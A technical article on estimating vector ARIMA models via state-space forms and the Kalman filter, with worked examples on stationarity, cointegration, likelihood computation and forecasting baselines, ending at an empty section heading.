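# Kalman-filter estimation of vector ARIMA models and their use as baselines in multivariate forecasting

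## Vector ARIMA models and forecasting baselines

A vector ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model forecasts several time series together from their past values and past forecast errors. The version for a single series is older and far more common. Peter Whittle described its core in a 1951 thesis, and George Box and Gwilym Jenkins made it a standard tool with their 1970 textbook. Economists adopted vector models to study variables that influence one another. More recently, researchers who build neural networks for forecasting have used ARIMA models and vector autoregressions as baselines, reporting their errors alongside those of the networks. How much such a comparison proves depends on which model was fitted, and researchers use the model names loosely.

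### One series

Write y(t) for the value of a series at time t. An autoregression of order p, or AR(p), explains that value by the p values before it. An ARMA(p,q) model adds q moving-average terms, which are weighted errors from earlier steps:

y(t) = c + φ1 y(t-1) + ... + φp y(t-p) + ε(t) + θ1 ε(t-1) + ... + θq ε(t-q)

The error ε(t) is white noise, meaning that it has mean zero, constant variance and no correlation with the errors at other times. It is the part of y(t) that the past does not predict. The name "moving average" is slightly misleading, because the model does not average the observations. Autoregressive and moving-average terms differ in how long a shock lasts. Suppose a single shock lifts a series 8 units above its mean. In an AR(1) model with φ1 = 0.5, the series is 4, 2 and 1 units above the mean over the next three steps, and the distance keeps halving after that. In a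 model with only one moving-average term and θ1 = 0.5, the series is 4 units above the mean at the next step and back at the mean after that.

Many series have no fixed mean, so forecasters usually difference them, replacing each value with its change, y(t) - y(t-1). An ARIMA(p,d,q) model differences the series d times and fits an ARMA(p,q) model to the result. For example, an ARIMA(1,1,1) model might have φ1 = 0.5, θ1 = 0.3 and no constant. If the last two values are 100 and 104 and the last forecast was 2 units too low, the next forecast is 104 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 106.6. With p = q = 0 and d = 1, the model is a random walk, and its best forecast is the last value. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, object to papers that credit ARIMA with a special ability to handle non-stationary data. They point out that ARIMA handles it only by differencing,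 which can also be applied to the inputs of a neural network.

Fitting an ARIMA model includes choosing p, d and q. In the traditional procedure, described in Nau's *Slides on ARIMA models*, the analyst differences the series until it looks stable, uses the autocorrelations to decide which lags to include, fits the model, and checks that no pattern remains in the residuals. Software now automates the search. The automatic routine in *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) uses statistical tests to choose d, up to 2, and tries values of p and q up to 5, with a penalty for extra parameters.

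Machine-learning papers often list a baseline called "ARIMA with Kalman filter". This is usually a one-series ARIMA model fitted to each series separately. The Kalman filter is a way to compute the likelihood needed to estimate the coefficients, not a different forecasting model. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed data under the model. To compute it, a program can rewrite the model in state-space form and run the filter, which updates a forecast and its variance with each new observation. The filter returns the log-likelihood for one trial set of parameters, as the textbook chapter *Maximum Likelihood with the Kalman Filter* explains, and an optimiser runs it repeatedly to find a better set.

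R's documentation describes using a Kalman filter to compute the exact likelihood of ordinary ARIMA models. Anyone who fits one in R by exact likelihood has therefore used a Kalman filter, even if their paper doesn't mention it. Other algorithms compute the same likelihood. JD+'s *Estimation of ARMA models* lists four algorithms for the exact likelihood, with the Kalman filter as the default. The econometrics package gretl defaults to a faster algorithm when the data are complete and uses the Kalman filter when values are missing. A reader therefore can't infer p, d, q or the seasonal terms from the label "Kalman filter".

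### Several series

Now stack the N values observed at time t into a vector y(t). A vector autoregression, VAR(p), makes each series a linear function of the last p values of all the series, and a VARMA(p,q) model adds q lags of the errors. Leaving out the constants:

y(t) = Φ1 y(t-1) + ... + Φp y(t-p) + ε(t) + Θ1 ε(t-1) + ... + Θq ε(t-q)

Each Φ and each Θ is an N × N matrix. The (i, j) entry of Φ1 is the weight of series j's previous value in the equation for series i, and the (i, j) entry of Θ1 is the weight of series j's previous error. Some texts subtract the moving-average terms, which flips the sign of every Θ. The errors have an N × N covariance matrix Σ. Its off-diagonal entries allow errors in different series to be correlated at the same time step, as when a storm slows traffic at two road sensors in the same five minutes.

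Suppose two neighbouring sensors read 10 above and 4 below their means, and the VAR(1) coefficient matrix Φ1 has rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.5). The VAR(1) forecasts the next deviations from the mean as 0.6 × 10 - 0.3 × 4 = 4.8 for the first sensor and 0.2 × 10 - 0.5 × 4 = 0 for the second. Two separate AR(1) models with the same own-lag weights would forecast 6 above and 2 below, because each uses only its own sensor's last reading.

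A vector ARIMA model, or VARIMA(p,d,q), is a VARMA(p,q) model of series that have been differenced d times. Differencing every series can discard information when the series are cointegrated, meaning that they wander individually but stay close to one another. Econometricians use a modified VAR, the vector error correction model, for cointegrated series.

### Stationarity and invertibility

A process is stationary when its mean, variance and correlations across time stay constant. A VAR(1) is stationary if the eigenvalues of Φ1, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along particular directions, are all below one in absolute value, because shocks then die out. The matrix above has eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.3, so the slowest-fading shock loses a fifth of its size at each step and has about a tenth left after ten. Raising the cross-weights so that the rows become (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5,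 0.5) changes the eigenvalues to 1.1 and 0, and the forecasts then grow by 10 per cent a step. Checking the series one by one would not reveal this growth, because each still has a modest weight on its own past. For p > 1, the same test applies to the companion matrix, which has Φ1 to Φp side by side in its top rows and identity matrices below that shift each lag back by one.

Invertibility is the matching condition on the moving-average side. A forecaster cannot observe the errors and has to recover them from the data, in the VARMA(1,1) case by ε(t) = y(t) - Φ1 y(t-1) - Θ1 ε(t-1). A wrong guess about the first error carries into every later one, multiplied by -Θ1 at each step, and fades if the eigenvalues of Θ1 are below one in absolute value. If Θ1 has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), its eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.3, so the model is invertible. For larger q, the same test applies to a companion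 matrix built from -Θ1 to -Θq. Düker, Matteson and colleagues (2025), in *Vector AutoRegressive Moving Average Models*, state both conditions through determinants, requiring that det Φ(z) and det Θ(z) not vanish for any complex z with |z| ≤ 1, where Φ(z) = I - Φ1 z - ... - Φp z^p and Θ(z) = I + Θ1 z + ... + Θq z^q. The two tests are equivalent because the roots of these determinants are the reciprocals of the companion matrices' nonzero eigenvalues.

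An invertible VARMA model can also be written as a pure VAR with infinitely many lags. For the VARMA(1,1), the coefficient matrix at lag 1 is Φ1 + Θ1, and each later matrix is the previous one multiplied by -Θ1. In the two-sensor example, these matrices shrink roughly like powers of 0.6. A VAR would need about ten lags, or 40 coefficients, before the omitted weights fell to around one per cent of those at lag 1, while the VARMA model has only eight coefficients. Wilms, Basu and colleagues (2017) argue for VARMA models largely because they need fewer coefficients, in *Sparse Identification and Estimation of Large-Scale Vector AutoRegressive Moving Averages*.

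### Where moving-average terms come from

Dependence on past errors is mostly a by-product of what people choose to record. If a set of series follows a VAR exactly, but an analyst keeps only some of them, adds some together, or stores weekly totals of daily values, the resulting series generally follow a VARMA model rather than a finite VAR, as Dufour and Jouini (2008) note in *Asymptotic distributions for some quasi-efficient estimators in echelon-form VARMA models*. They add that trend and seasonal adjustment also lead out of the VAR class. Applying the same operations to a VARMA model produces another VARMA model, which Dufour and Pelletier (2021) count among the reasons for using VARMA models.

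Zhang, Joe and Nolde (2022), in *Margin-closed vector autoregressive time series models*, work through a small case of dropping a series. Series 2 follows its own past, and series 1 follows series 2 with a delay:

y1(t) = a y2(t-1) + ε1(t)

y2(t) = b y2(t-1) + ε2(t)

The two errors are independent with variance one. Together the series form a VAR(1). To see what series 1 looks like alone, subtract b y1(t-1) from y1(t). The terms in y2 collapse to an error, and what remains is

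y1(t) - b y1(t-1) = ε1(t) - b ε1(t-1) + a ε2(t-1)

The right-hand side is correlated with its own value one step earlier but not with any earlier value, as in a first-order moving average. Series 1 is therefore an ARMA(1,1) process, unless a or b is zero. With a = b = 0.5, it has φ1 = 0.5 and θ1 of about -0.38.

Similarly, the sum of two independent AR(1) series with coefficients 0.8 and 0.3 is an ARMA(2,1) process. Archives that store averages of more frequent sensor readings also aggregate data over time.

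The moving-average part may still be small. In the example with a = b = 0.5, the correlation between y1(t) and y1(t-2) after allowing for y1(t-1) is only 0.048. It would take roughly 1,800 observations for a value of that size to be two standard errors from zero, and with fewer an AR(1) would look adequate. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that the general theorem helps much in practice, since its bounds on the orders of the resulting models can be wide. The theorem has exceptions too, such as a VAR with diagonal coefficient matrices, where each series is an autoregression by itself.

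VARs nevertheless dominate applied work. Düker and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of VARs, which directly extend linear regression, whereas VARMA models are harder to specify and estimate and can describe the same process with different parameter values.

### How the number of parameters grows

A VARMA(p,q) model of N series has N²(p+q) coefficients in its Φ and Θ matrices, N constants and N(N+1)/2 distinct entries in Σ. The table gives these counts for three series and for 207, the number of road sensors in a Los Angeles dataset that many traffic-forecasting papers use to test their models.

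| Model, with constants and error (co)variances | General N | N = 3 | N = 207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N separate ARMA(1,1) models | 4N | 12 | 828 |
| VAR(1) | N² + N + N(N+1)/2 | 18 | 64,584 |
| VARMA(1,1) | 2N² + N + N(N+1)/2 | 27 | 107,433 |
| VAR(10) | 10N² + N + N(N+1)/2 | 99 | 450,225 |

The VAR(1), VAR(10) and VARMA(1,1) are all routine to estimate for three series, but for 207 series the difficulty depends on the model. Least squares can fit a VAR one equation at a time. Each equation of the VAR(1) has only 208 unknowns, and a few months of five-minute readings provide many times that number of observations. Each equation of the VAR(10) has 2,071 unknowns, which could not be estimated from 500 monthly observations without further restrictions. The VARMA(1,1) has fewer parameters than the VAR(10), but it cannot be fitted one equation at a time by least squares because its past errors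 depend on all the coefficients at once. A likelihood routine has to search over all 85,698 coefficients jointly. When a paper reports "ARIMA" on hundreds of series, this is a good reason to suspect that each series was fitted separately.

### Measuring forecast error

The forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages its absolute value, the mean squared error (MSE) averages its square, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, in the units of the data. Suppose a traffic sensor records speeds of 60, 62, 58 and then, in a sudden jam, 30. Forecaster A predicted 59, 61, 57 and 37, and forecaster B predicted 57, 59, 55 and 33. A's errors are 1, 1, 1 and -7, which give an MAE of 2.5, an MSE of 13 and an RMSE of about 3.6. B's errors are 3, 3, 3 and -3, which give an MAE of 3, an MSE of 9 and an RMSE of 3. A has the lower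 MAE but the higher RMSE because squaring gives its one large miss more weight.

The choice of error measure also favours some fitting methods. According to forecasting slides from DHIS2, a health-information platform, the mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen papers that score every model by MAE but train the proposed model on absolute error and its competitors on squared error. ARIMA and VAR forecasts are normally means. This makes no difference on symmetric data, but it puts them at a disadvantage on MAE when forecasting speeds that are steady most of the day and occasionally collapse.

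All three measures depend on the scale of the data, so an MAE of 2.5 on one dataset is not comparable to an MAE of 2.5 on another. Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006) discusses removing this dependence by dividing by the error of a benchmark method, usually the forecast that repeats the last value.

### What a baseline is for

That division builds a baseline into the measure. A baseline is a simpler or established method whose error is compared with a new method's error. The simplest baselines are naive forecasts, which repeat the last value or the value one season ago, or take the historical average (HA) for the same time of day or week. Such forecasts can be hard to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues stress that no method improves on the last value of a true random walk except by luck, and stock prices and wind speeds come close to random walks. The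 textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a finding by Morlidge that half of the business forecasts across several firms did no better than repeating the last value.

A classical model such as ARIMA or VAR is harder for a new method to beat than a naive rule, because it has estimated coefficients and can exploit regularities that naive rules miss. It counts as a tuned baseline only when researchers have chosen its orders, seasonal terms and inputs as carefully as they tuned the new method. Tuning can make a large difference. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting under planned interventions, ran its regression baselines at default settings and then with minimal tuning, which raised their skill scores by 7 to 9 points. The tuned variants were picked on the test data, so the gain is optimistic, and the best pretrained models still stayed well ahead. By contrast, the survey *LLM-based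 Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a tuned single-layer linear model matched many leading transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Comparisons can also under-tune the neural models. *SynForecast* (2026), a study of training forecasters on synthetic series, compares small learned models with statistical methods over ten combinations of data frequency and history length. A statistical method had the lowest error in nine of them, and in two of those it simply repeated the value from one season earlier. But on hourly data with the full history, training a network for 1,000 steps instead of 300 closed most of its gap with that seasonal rule, bringing its scaled error to 1.192 against the rule's 1.188. Ebrahim and El-Kotory repeat the complaint that evaluations of large pretrained forecasters use under-tuned classical baselines. They gave the classical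 methods an automatic search and the correct seasonal period, and found that neither those methods nor Google's pretrained TimesFM-3 was consistently better over 7,200 simulated series.

A baseline needs access to the right information as well as good tuning. Hewamalage and colleagues often find non-seasonal models used as benchmarks for long-range forecasts of seasonal series, including in papers at leading conferences. If a network that takes the time of day and data from 207 road sensors as input beats a non-seasonal ARIMA model fitted to one sensor at a time, the reader cannot tell whether the improvement comes from the network's architecture, the neighbouring sensors or the daily cycle. A VAR on the same sensors would show how much the neighbours contribute to a linear forecast, and adding a seasonal term would show how much the time of day contributes.

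## Writing the model in state-space form

The Kalman filter requires a model in state-space form, in which one vector, called the state, contains everything about the past that matters for the future, including the unobserved errors. Fitting a VARMA model this way starts with finding the matrices that put it in that form.

### The two equations

For a model without constants, the state equation moves the state forward by one step and the observation equation reads the N series off it:

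x(t) = A x(t-1) + G ε(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

| Symbol | Meaning | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| x(t) | state vector with m components | m × 1 |
| A | transition matrix | m × m |
| G | loading matrix, which spreads the new errors over the state | m × N |
| C | observation matrix | N × m |
| Σ | covariance matrix of the errors ε(t) | N × N |

Madsen's *Time Series Analysis* gives a more general version with a second noise term in the observation equation, which can represent measurement error. In the layouts derived below, that term is zero, so the state determines the observation exactly.

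### Stacking a VARMA model

The most direct layout puts into the state every quantity that the next step of the model will need. In a VARMA(2,1), the equation for y(t+1) uses y(t), y(t-1) and ε(t). Stacking these three vectors gives a state with 3N components, and the matrices, written in N × N blocks, are

```
    | Φ1  Φ2  Θ1 |        | I |
A = | I   0   0  |    G = | 0 |    C = | I  0  0 |
    | 0   0   0  |        | I |
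```

The top row of A and the top block of G form the VARMA equation. The middle row of A copies the previous observation into the slot for older values. The bottom row of A removes the old error, and the bottom block of G replaces it with the new one. For general p and q, the top row of A is Φ1 to Φp followed by Θ1 to Θq, and identity blocks below it shift each stored value or error back by one lag.

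SAS's *VARMAX Procedure* documents this stacked layout, and Fulton's *Source code for statsmodels.tsa.statespace.varmax* implements it in statsmodels, a Python statistics library. Both keep one block for y(t) even when p = 0, because C selects the observation from the state. The state therefore has N(max(p,1) + q) components. SAS subtracts the moving-average terms and Fulton adds them, so their Θ matrices have opposite signs.

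The stacked state is often larger than it needs to be. In the VARMA(2,1), the next observation is

y(t+1) = Φ1 y(t) + [Φ2 y(t-1) + Θ1 ε(t)] + ε(t+1)

Only the sum in brackets matters, not its two parts. Call this sum the carry-over u(t). The state can then be y(t) and u(t), with 2N components:

```
A = | Φ1  I |    G = | I  |    C = | I  0 |
    | Φ2  0 |        | Θ1 |
```

In general, this companion layout has r = max(p, q+1) blocks. The first block column of A contains Φ1 to Φr, the blocks just above the diagonal are identity matrices, and G stacks I, Θ1, ..., Θr-1. Any coefficient the model lacks is set to zero. Madsen gives this layout for a single series, as does Slud (2017) in *State Space Representations for ARMA Processes*. Slud thinks R's Kalman forecasting function uses it.

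Forecasts can fill the same r blocks. The state is then y(t) followed by the forecasts, made at time t, of y(t+1) up to y(t+r-1). *Representation of an ARMA(p,q) as state space model* derives this for one series from the fact that future errors have mean zero given the past. When a new error arrives, it changes the forecast j steps ahead by Ψj ε(t), where Ψ0 = I and

Ψj = Φ1 Ψj-1 + ... + Φp Ψj-p + Θj

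with Ψ equal to zero at negative indices. The loading matrix G stacks Ψ0 to Ψr-1. Paulin and Elvira (2026), in *Scalable estimation of VARMA models*, use this layout for vectors, though their printed loading matrix runs on to Ψr, one block more than the state has room for.

Not every state-space form for a single series carries over to several. The one Slud finds easiest to justify builds an autoregression from the errors, then takes a weighted sum of its recent values, with the moving-average coefficients as weights. This reverses the order of the autoregressive and moving-average operations. The order doesn't matter when the coefficients are scalars, but matrices generally don't commute, so the same Φ and Θ would describe a different process.

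Two other layouts shrink the state by moving terms into the observation equation. Düker and colleagues present one, due to Metaxoglou and Smith, in which past observations enter as regressors and the state holds only error terms. Slud mentions another, from a textbook by Brockwell and Davis, which keeps only forecasts in the state and adds the current error in the observation equation. For a single series, its state has max(p,q) components. The table compares the state sizes, using the 207 Los Angeles road sensors as the large case.

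| Layout | State dimension | VARMA(1,1), N = 207 | VARMA(3,3), N = 207 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked values and errors | N(max(p,1) + q) | 414 | 1,242 |
| Companion, or forecasts as the state | N max(p, q+1) | 414 | 828 |
| Errors only, past values as regressors | N(q+1) | 414 | 828 |
| Forecasts only, current error added at observation | N max(p,q) | 207 | 621 |

With the same coefficients, the stacked, companion and forecast layouts describe the same process and give the same likelihood, but they differ in computing time because a standard filter's work at each step grows roughly as the cube of the state dimension. de Jong and Penzer (2004), in *The ARMA model in state space form*, recommend layouts with the smallest possible state. The formulas in the table can give a larger state than necessary, since Paulin and Elvira point out that common factors or coefficient matrices of reduced rank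 allow a smaller one. For example, if Θ1 in a VARMA(1,1) has rank one, the carry-over Θ1 ε(t) always lies along one direction, so a single number can replace its N components.

### Differencing first or keeping the levels

To handle the differencing in a VARIMA(p,d,q) model, the analyst can either difference the data first and fit a VARMA(p,q) model to the result, or leave the data undifferenced and include the levels in the state. The two approaches give the same coefficient estimates when the data are complete and the starting level is treated as wholly unknown, but different estimates when values are missing.

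Differencing d times uses up the first d observations, which is seldom a serious loss. Gaps within the series are a bigger problem. If y(t) is missing, the changes into and out of time t are both unknown, so one gap in the data becomes two gaps in the first differences and three in the second differences. If 5 per cent of readings are missing at random, nearly 10 per cent of first differences and 14 per cent of second differences are missing. Differencing also discards information about the missing changes. If a gap falls between readings of 104 and 110, the two missing changes must add up to 6, but that total cannot be recovered from the differenced data.

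The differenced model also forecasts changes, so the forecaster has to add them to the last level in the sample, which is impossible if that level is missing. The variances of these forecast errors can't simply be added to get the variance for the level, because errors for successive changes share shocks. In an ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ1 = -0.5 and error variance one, the forecast errors for the next two changes have variances 1 and 1.25, which add up to 2.25. The variance of the two-step forecast error for the level is only 1.25, because half of the first shock is reversed a step later.

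To keep the levels in the state instead, start from any layout for the differenced series, with state xw(t) and matrices Aw, Gw and Cw. For d = 1, put y(t-1) on top of that state:

```
A = | I  Cw |    G = | 0  |    C = | I  Cw |
    | 0  Aw |        | Gw |
```

The top row of A adds the latest change to the old level, and C adds the current change to the result to obtain y(t). Each further round of differencing adds another block of N running sums to the state, so d rounds add d·N components in total.

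A gap in the data now removes only the missing value itself. As Madsen explains, the filter skips its update at that step and carries the predicted state forward. The next observed level then gives the total change over the gap. Düker and colleagues trace the filter's use for exact VARMA likelihoods with missing data to papers from 1983 to 1985. Forecasts of the levels and their variances come directly from the state, so the forecast changes don't have to be summed afterwards.

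Keeping the undifferenced level in the state makes the state larger and the filter harder to initialize. The filter can start from the long-run mean and variance of a differenced series, but a nonstationary level has neither, so Madsen suggests a very large starting variance. Fulton's class assumes a stationary start by default and takes p and q but no d, so its users normally difference the data themselves.

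### Series that stay tied together

Differencing a series that has no wandering level does harm. If the series is already white noise, its first difference is ε(t) - ε(t-1), a moving average with θ1 = -1. This value is on the boundary where invertibility fails, so the effect of a wrong guess about the first error never fades. An analyst would normally notice the problem in a single series, but with several series it can happen even when each one, taken alone, clearly needs differencing.

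The cause is cointegration. *NonSTOP* (2016), a paper on online forecasting, defines it formally: the first differences are stationary, and so is some weighted combination of the levels themselves. Suppose a wholesale price follows a random walk and a retail price equals last week's wholesale price plus an error, leaving out the constant margin:

y1(t) = y1(t-1) + ε1(t)

y2(t) = y1(t-1) + ε2(t)

Both prices wander without limit, but the gap y2(t) - y1(t) is ε2(t) - ε1(t), which never strays far from zero. In levels this is a VAR(1) with no moving-average part at all. Differencing both series gives

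y1(t) - y1(t-1) = ε1(t)

y2(t) - y2(t-1) = ε2(t) + ε1(t-1) - ε2(t-1)

This is a moving average whose Θ1 has rows (0, 0) and (1, -1) and eigenvalues 0 and -1. It is not invertible, so no VAR in the differences reproduces it exactly, however many lags it has. If the two errors are independent with variance 1, the levels model forecasts the retail price one week ahead with error variance 1. The best VAR(k) in the differences has error variance 1 + 2/(2k+1), which is 67 per cent higher than the levels model's with one lag and about 10 per cent higher with ten.

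Longer forecasts from the differenced model are worse. Suppose both prices have stood at 100 for some time and an error then lifts the retail price to 110. The levels model forecasts a return to 100 the following week. The best VAR(1) in the differences forecasts that the price will fall by 3.3, then rise by 1.1, and eventually settle at 107.5, because it has no term that pulls the two prices back together. A paper that differences every series before fitting a VAR can therefore weaken its own baseline.

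Adding moving-average terms to the differenced model does not reliably solve the problem, because estimation routines often require invertibility. Fulton's code enforces it by default, and Paulin and Elvira use a parametrisation that covers only strictly invertible models. Such routines can approach an eigenvalue of -1 but cannot reach it.

The usual remedy is the error-correction form. Subtracting y(t-1) from both sides of a VARMA(p,q) in levels and collecting terms gives

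y(t) - y(t-1) = Π y(t-1) + Γ1 Δy(t-1) + ... + Γp-1 Δy(t-p+1) + ε(t) + Θ1 ε(t-1) + ... + Θq ε(t-q)

where Δy(t) is short for y(t) - y(t-1), Π = Φ1 + ... + Φp - I, and Γi = -(Φi+1 + ... + Φp). The new term is Π y(t-1), which lets the levels influence the next change. Athanasopoulos, Poskitt and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting with EC-VARMA Models*, factor it as Π = αβ', where α and β each have N rows and ρ columns. The columns of β are the stationary combinations, and α sets how strongly each series responds to them. If ρ = 0, then Π vanishes and differencing everything was right. If ρ = N, the series are stationary in levels and need no differencing.

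For the two prices, ρ = 1, β = (1, -1)' and α = (0, 1)'. The retail equation becomes

y2(t) - y2(t-1) = [y1(t-1) - y2(t-1)] + ε2(t)

so a retail price 10 above the wholesale price should fall by 10 the next week. The troublesome moving-average part has gone. *Cointegrated Continuous-time Linear State Space and MCARMA Models* (2016) gives the general reason for using such a form: every term in it is stationary, yet it keeps the information about which series move together.

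A model in error-correction form can use the same companion layout once its restricted coefficients are converted back to levels. The conversion is Φ1 = I + Π + Γ1, Φi = Γi - Γi-1 for 1 < i < p, and Φp = -Γp-1. When p = 1, it reduces to Φ1 = I + Π. Mélard, Roy and Saidi evaluate the exact likelihood of models in error-correction form in *Exact Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Structured or unit root Multivariate Time Series*.

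The modeller still has to choose ρ. Johansen's standard test assumes a finite-order VAR, and Athanasopoulos and colleagues find that its results are distorted when the data have a moving-average part. They choose ρ with a criterion that needs no model of the short-run dynamics and is based on the correlations between combinations of y(t) and combinations of y(t-1).

### The running example

The calculations that follow use a VARIMA(0,1,1) model of two series:

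y(t) - y(t-1) = ε(t) + Θ ε(t-1)

```
Θ = | -0.5   0.2 |    Σ = | 1  0 |
    |  0    -0.4 |        | 0  1 |
```

The next step reverses half of any error in series 1 and 40 per cent of any error in series 2, and it also adds 20 per cent of the series 2 error to series 1. If the series stand at 100 and 50 and their latest errors were 2 and 1, the carry-over Θ ε(t) is -0.8 and -0.4, so the forecasts are 99.2 and 49.6 at every horizon. In SAS's notation, the entries of Θ for the same model are 0.5, -0.2, 0 and 0.4.

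The eigenvalues of Θ are -0.5 and -0.4, so the model is invertible. The permanent effect of an error on the levels is (I + Θ) ε(t), where I + Θ has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.6). The determinant of I + Θ is 0.3, not zero, so no weighted combination of the two series cancels the permanent effects. The series are therefore not cointegrated, and differencing both is safe.

After differencing, the companion layout has a state of four components: the two current changes and the two carry-overs.

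```
    | 0  0  1  0 |        |  1     0   |
A = | 0  0  0  1 |    G = |  0     1   |    C = | 1  0  0  0 |
    | 0  0  0  0 |        | -0.5   0.2 |        | 0  1  0  0 |
    | 0  0  0  0 |        |  0    -0.4 |
```

The noise that enters the state at each step has covariance

```
         |  1     0    -0.5    0    |
GΣG' =   |  0     1     0.2   -0.4  |
         | -0.5   0.2   0.29  -0.08 |
         |  0    -0.4  -0.08   0.16 |
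```

To keep the levels, add d·N = 2 components at the top for y1(t-1) and y2(t-1):

```
    | 1  0  1  0  0  0 |        |  0     0   |
    | 0  1  0  1  0  0 |        |  0     0   |
A = | 0  0  0  0  1  0 |    G = |  1     0   |    C = | 1  0  1  0  0  0 |
    | 0  0  0  0  0  1 |        |  0     1   |        | 0  1  0  1  0  0 |
    | 0  0  0  0  0  0 |        | -0.5   0.2 |
    | 0  0  0  0  0  0 |        |  0    -0.4 |
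```

Six components are more than this model needs. Moving y(t-1) to the right-hand side turns it into a VARMA(1,1) in levels with Φ1 = I, and the companion layout for that has only four: the two current levels and the two carry-overs. In general, a VARIMA(p,d,q) is a VARMA(p+d,q) in levels, with N max(p+d, q+1) components. In the example, G, C and Σ are the same as for the differenced data, and A gains a one in each of its first two diagonal places:

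```
    | 1  0  1  0 |
A = | 0  1  0  1 |
    | 0  0  0  0 |
    | 0  0  0  0 |
```

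## Computing the likelihood and the forecasts with the Kalman filter

Given trial values for A, G, C and Σ, the Kalman filter goes through the sample one time step at a time. At each step it forecasts the observation from the earlier ones, computes the forecast error, and uses that error to correct its estimate of the state. The likelihood is calculated from the forecast errors and the covariance matrices that the trial values imply for them. Running the same recursion past the end of the sample gives the forecasts.

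### One cycle of the filter

The filter carries two quantities from step to step: an estimate of the state and the covariance matrix of the error in that estimate. Write x(t|s) for the estimate of x(t) that uses the observations up to time s, and P(t|s) for the covariance of its error. One cycle consists of these calculations:

```
Predict       x(t|t-1) = A x(t-1|t-1)
              P(t|t-1) = A P(t-1|t-1) A' + GΣG'

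Innovation    v(t) = y(t) - C x(t|t-1)
              F(t) = C P(t|t-1) C'

Gain          K(t) = P(t|t-1) C' F(t)^-1

Update        x(t|t) = x(t|t-1) + K(t) v(t)
              P(t|t) = P(t|t-1) - K(t) C P(t|t-1)
```

The prediction step multiplies the previous state estimate by the transition matrix A. Multiplying by A also carries forward the error in that estimate, and GΣG' adds the uncertainty from the new errors. The innovation v(t) is the observation minus its prediction, and F(t) is the covariance of v(t). A model with measurement error needs an extra term in F(t). *Decomposing the spectral density function of an ARMA process* (2026) includes this term and goes through the same steps for a single series.

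The gain K(t) sets how far each component of the state moves for a given innovation. It works like a regression slope, multiplying the covariance between the state and the innovation, P(t|t-1)C', by the inverse of the innovation's variance, F(t). If surprisingly high readings tend to go with a low carry-over, the matching entry of K(t) is negative, so a high reading lowers the estimate of the carry-over. The update also shrinks P, because each observation removes some uncertainty about the state. In the companion layout, y(t) is itself part of the state, so its variance drops to zero once it is observed, and only the carry-over stays uncertain.

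Programs define the gain differently. *State space models*, the documentation for the Python library DismalPy, defines it as A K(t), which turns an innovation directly into a correction to the next predicted state. The choice of definition does not change the filter's output.

The matrices F(t), K(t) and P(t|t) depend on the parameters and on which observations are missing, but not on the observed values, so a program could compute them before reading those values. Only the state estimates and the innovations depend on the observed values.

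### From innovations to the likelihood

The joint density of a sample is the density of the first observation, times the density of the second given the first, times the density of the third given the first two, and so on. *Maximum Likelihood with the Kalman Filter* builds the likelihood from this product. With Gaussian errors, y(t) given the past is Gaussian too, and the filter has already computed its mean, C x(t|t-1), and its covariance, F(t). Its density is therefore

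(2π)^(-N/2) · det F(t)^(-1/2) · exp(-½ v(t)' F(t)^-1 v(t))

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the T time steps:

log L = -(NT/2) log 2π - ½ Σ [log det F(t) + v(t)' F(t)^-1 v(t)]

The first term in brackets penalises a large predicted covariance, and the second penalises innovations that are large relative to that covariance. Overstating the covariance therefore does not improve the likelihood. For a single series with an innovation of 2, the bracket equals 4 if F = 1, about 2.4 if F = 4, and about 3.0 if F = 16.

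The sum equals the log of the Gaussian density of the whole sample, stacked into a single vector of NT numbers. The filter turns observations into innovations by subtracting from each y(t) a linear combination of earlier observations. The matrix of this transformation is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is one and it leaves the density unchanged. Innovations at different times are uncorrelated, because each is the part of an observation that the earlier ones could not predict linearly. The covariance matrix of the stacked innovations therefore has F(1) to F(T) along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its determinant is the product of their determinants, and its quadratic form is the sum of the quadratic forms for each period. For three series over 500 months, the direct calculation would need the inverse and determinant of a 1,500 × 1,500 matrix, whereas the filter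 inverts 500 matrices of size 3 × 3.

### Starting a stationary model

The first cycle has no previous estimate to work from, so the modeller must supply x(1|0) and P(1|0). A stationary model supplies them itself. Before any data arrive, the best estimate of the state is its long-run mean, which is zero in a model without constants, and the covariance is the one that a further time step leaves unchanged:

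P = A P A' + GΣG'

Engineers call this a Lyapunov equation. For a single AR(1) series it reads P = φ²P + σ², so P = σ²/(1 - φ²). In general it is a set of linear equations in the entries of P. Koopman, Shephard and Doornik (1998), in *SsfPack 2.0*, a manual for a library of state-space routines, stack those entries into a vector, vec(P), and solve

(I - A⊗A) vec(P) = vec(GΣG')

where A⊗A contains every product of two entries of A. In their example, an ARMA(2,1) with φ1 = 0.6, φ2 = 0.2, θ1 = -0.2 and error variance one, the series has variance 1.563 and the carry-over has variance 0.103.

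The solution becomes sensitive when the model is close to nonstationary. Raising φ from 0.99 to 0.999 in the AR(1) multiplies the starting variance by ten, from about 50 to about 500. The R Project's *Kalman Filtering* warns that R's long-standing method for this step sometimes performs poorly in such cases, and advises users to specify which of its two methods they want. The problem also grows with the number of series. Mélard and colleagues describe a direct method that finds the autocovariances needed for the start by solving pN² equations, or 42,849 for a VARMA(1,1) of 207 road sensors.

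The running example needs no equation solver once the data are in differences. Write w(t) = y(t) - y(t-1) for the change in the two series, so that w(t) = ε(t) + Θ ε(t-1) and the state consists of w(t) and the carry-over Θ ε(t). With Σ = I, the changes have covariance I + ΘΘ', the carry-overs have covariance ΘΘ', and the covariance of the carry-overs with the changes is Θ. Together these give

```
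         |  1.29  -0.08  -0.5    0    |
P(1|0) = | -0.08   1.16   0.2   -0.4  |
         | -0.5    0.2    0.29  -0.08 |
         |  0     -0.4   -0.08   0.16 |
```

### Two steps of the running example

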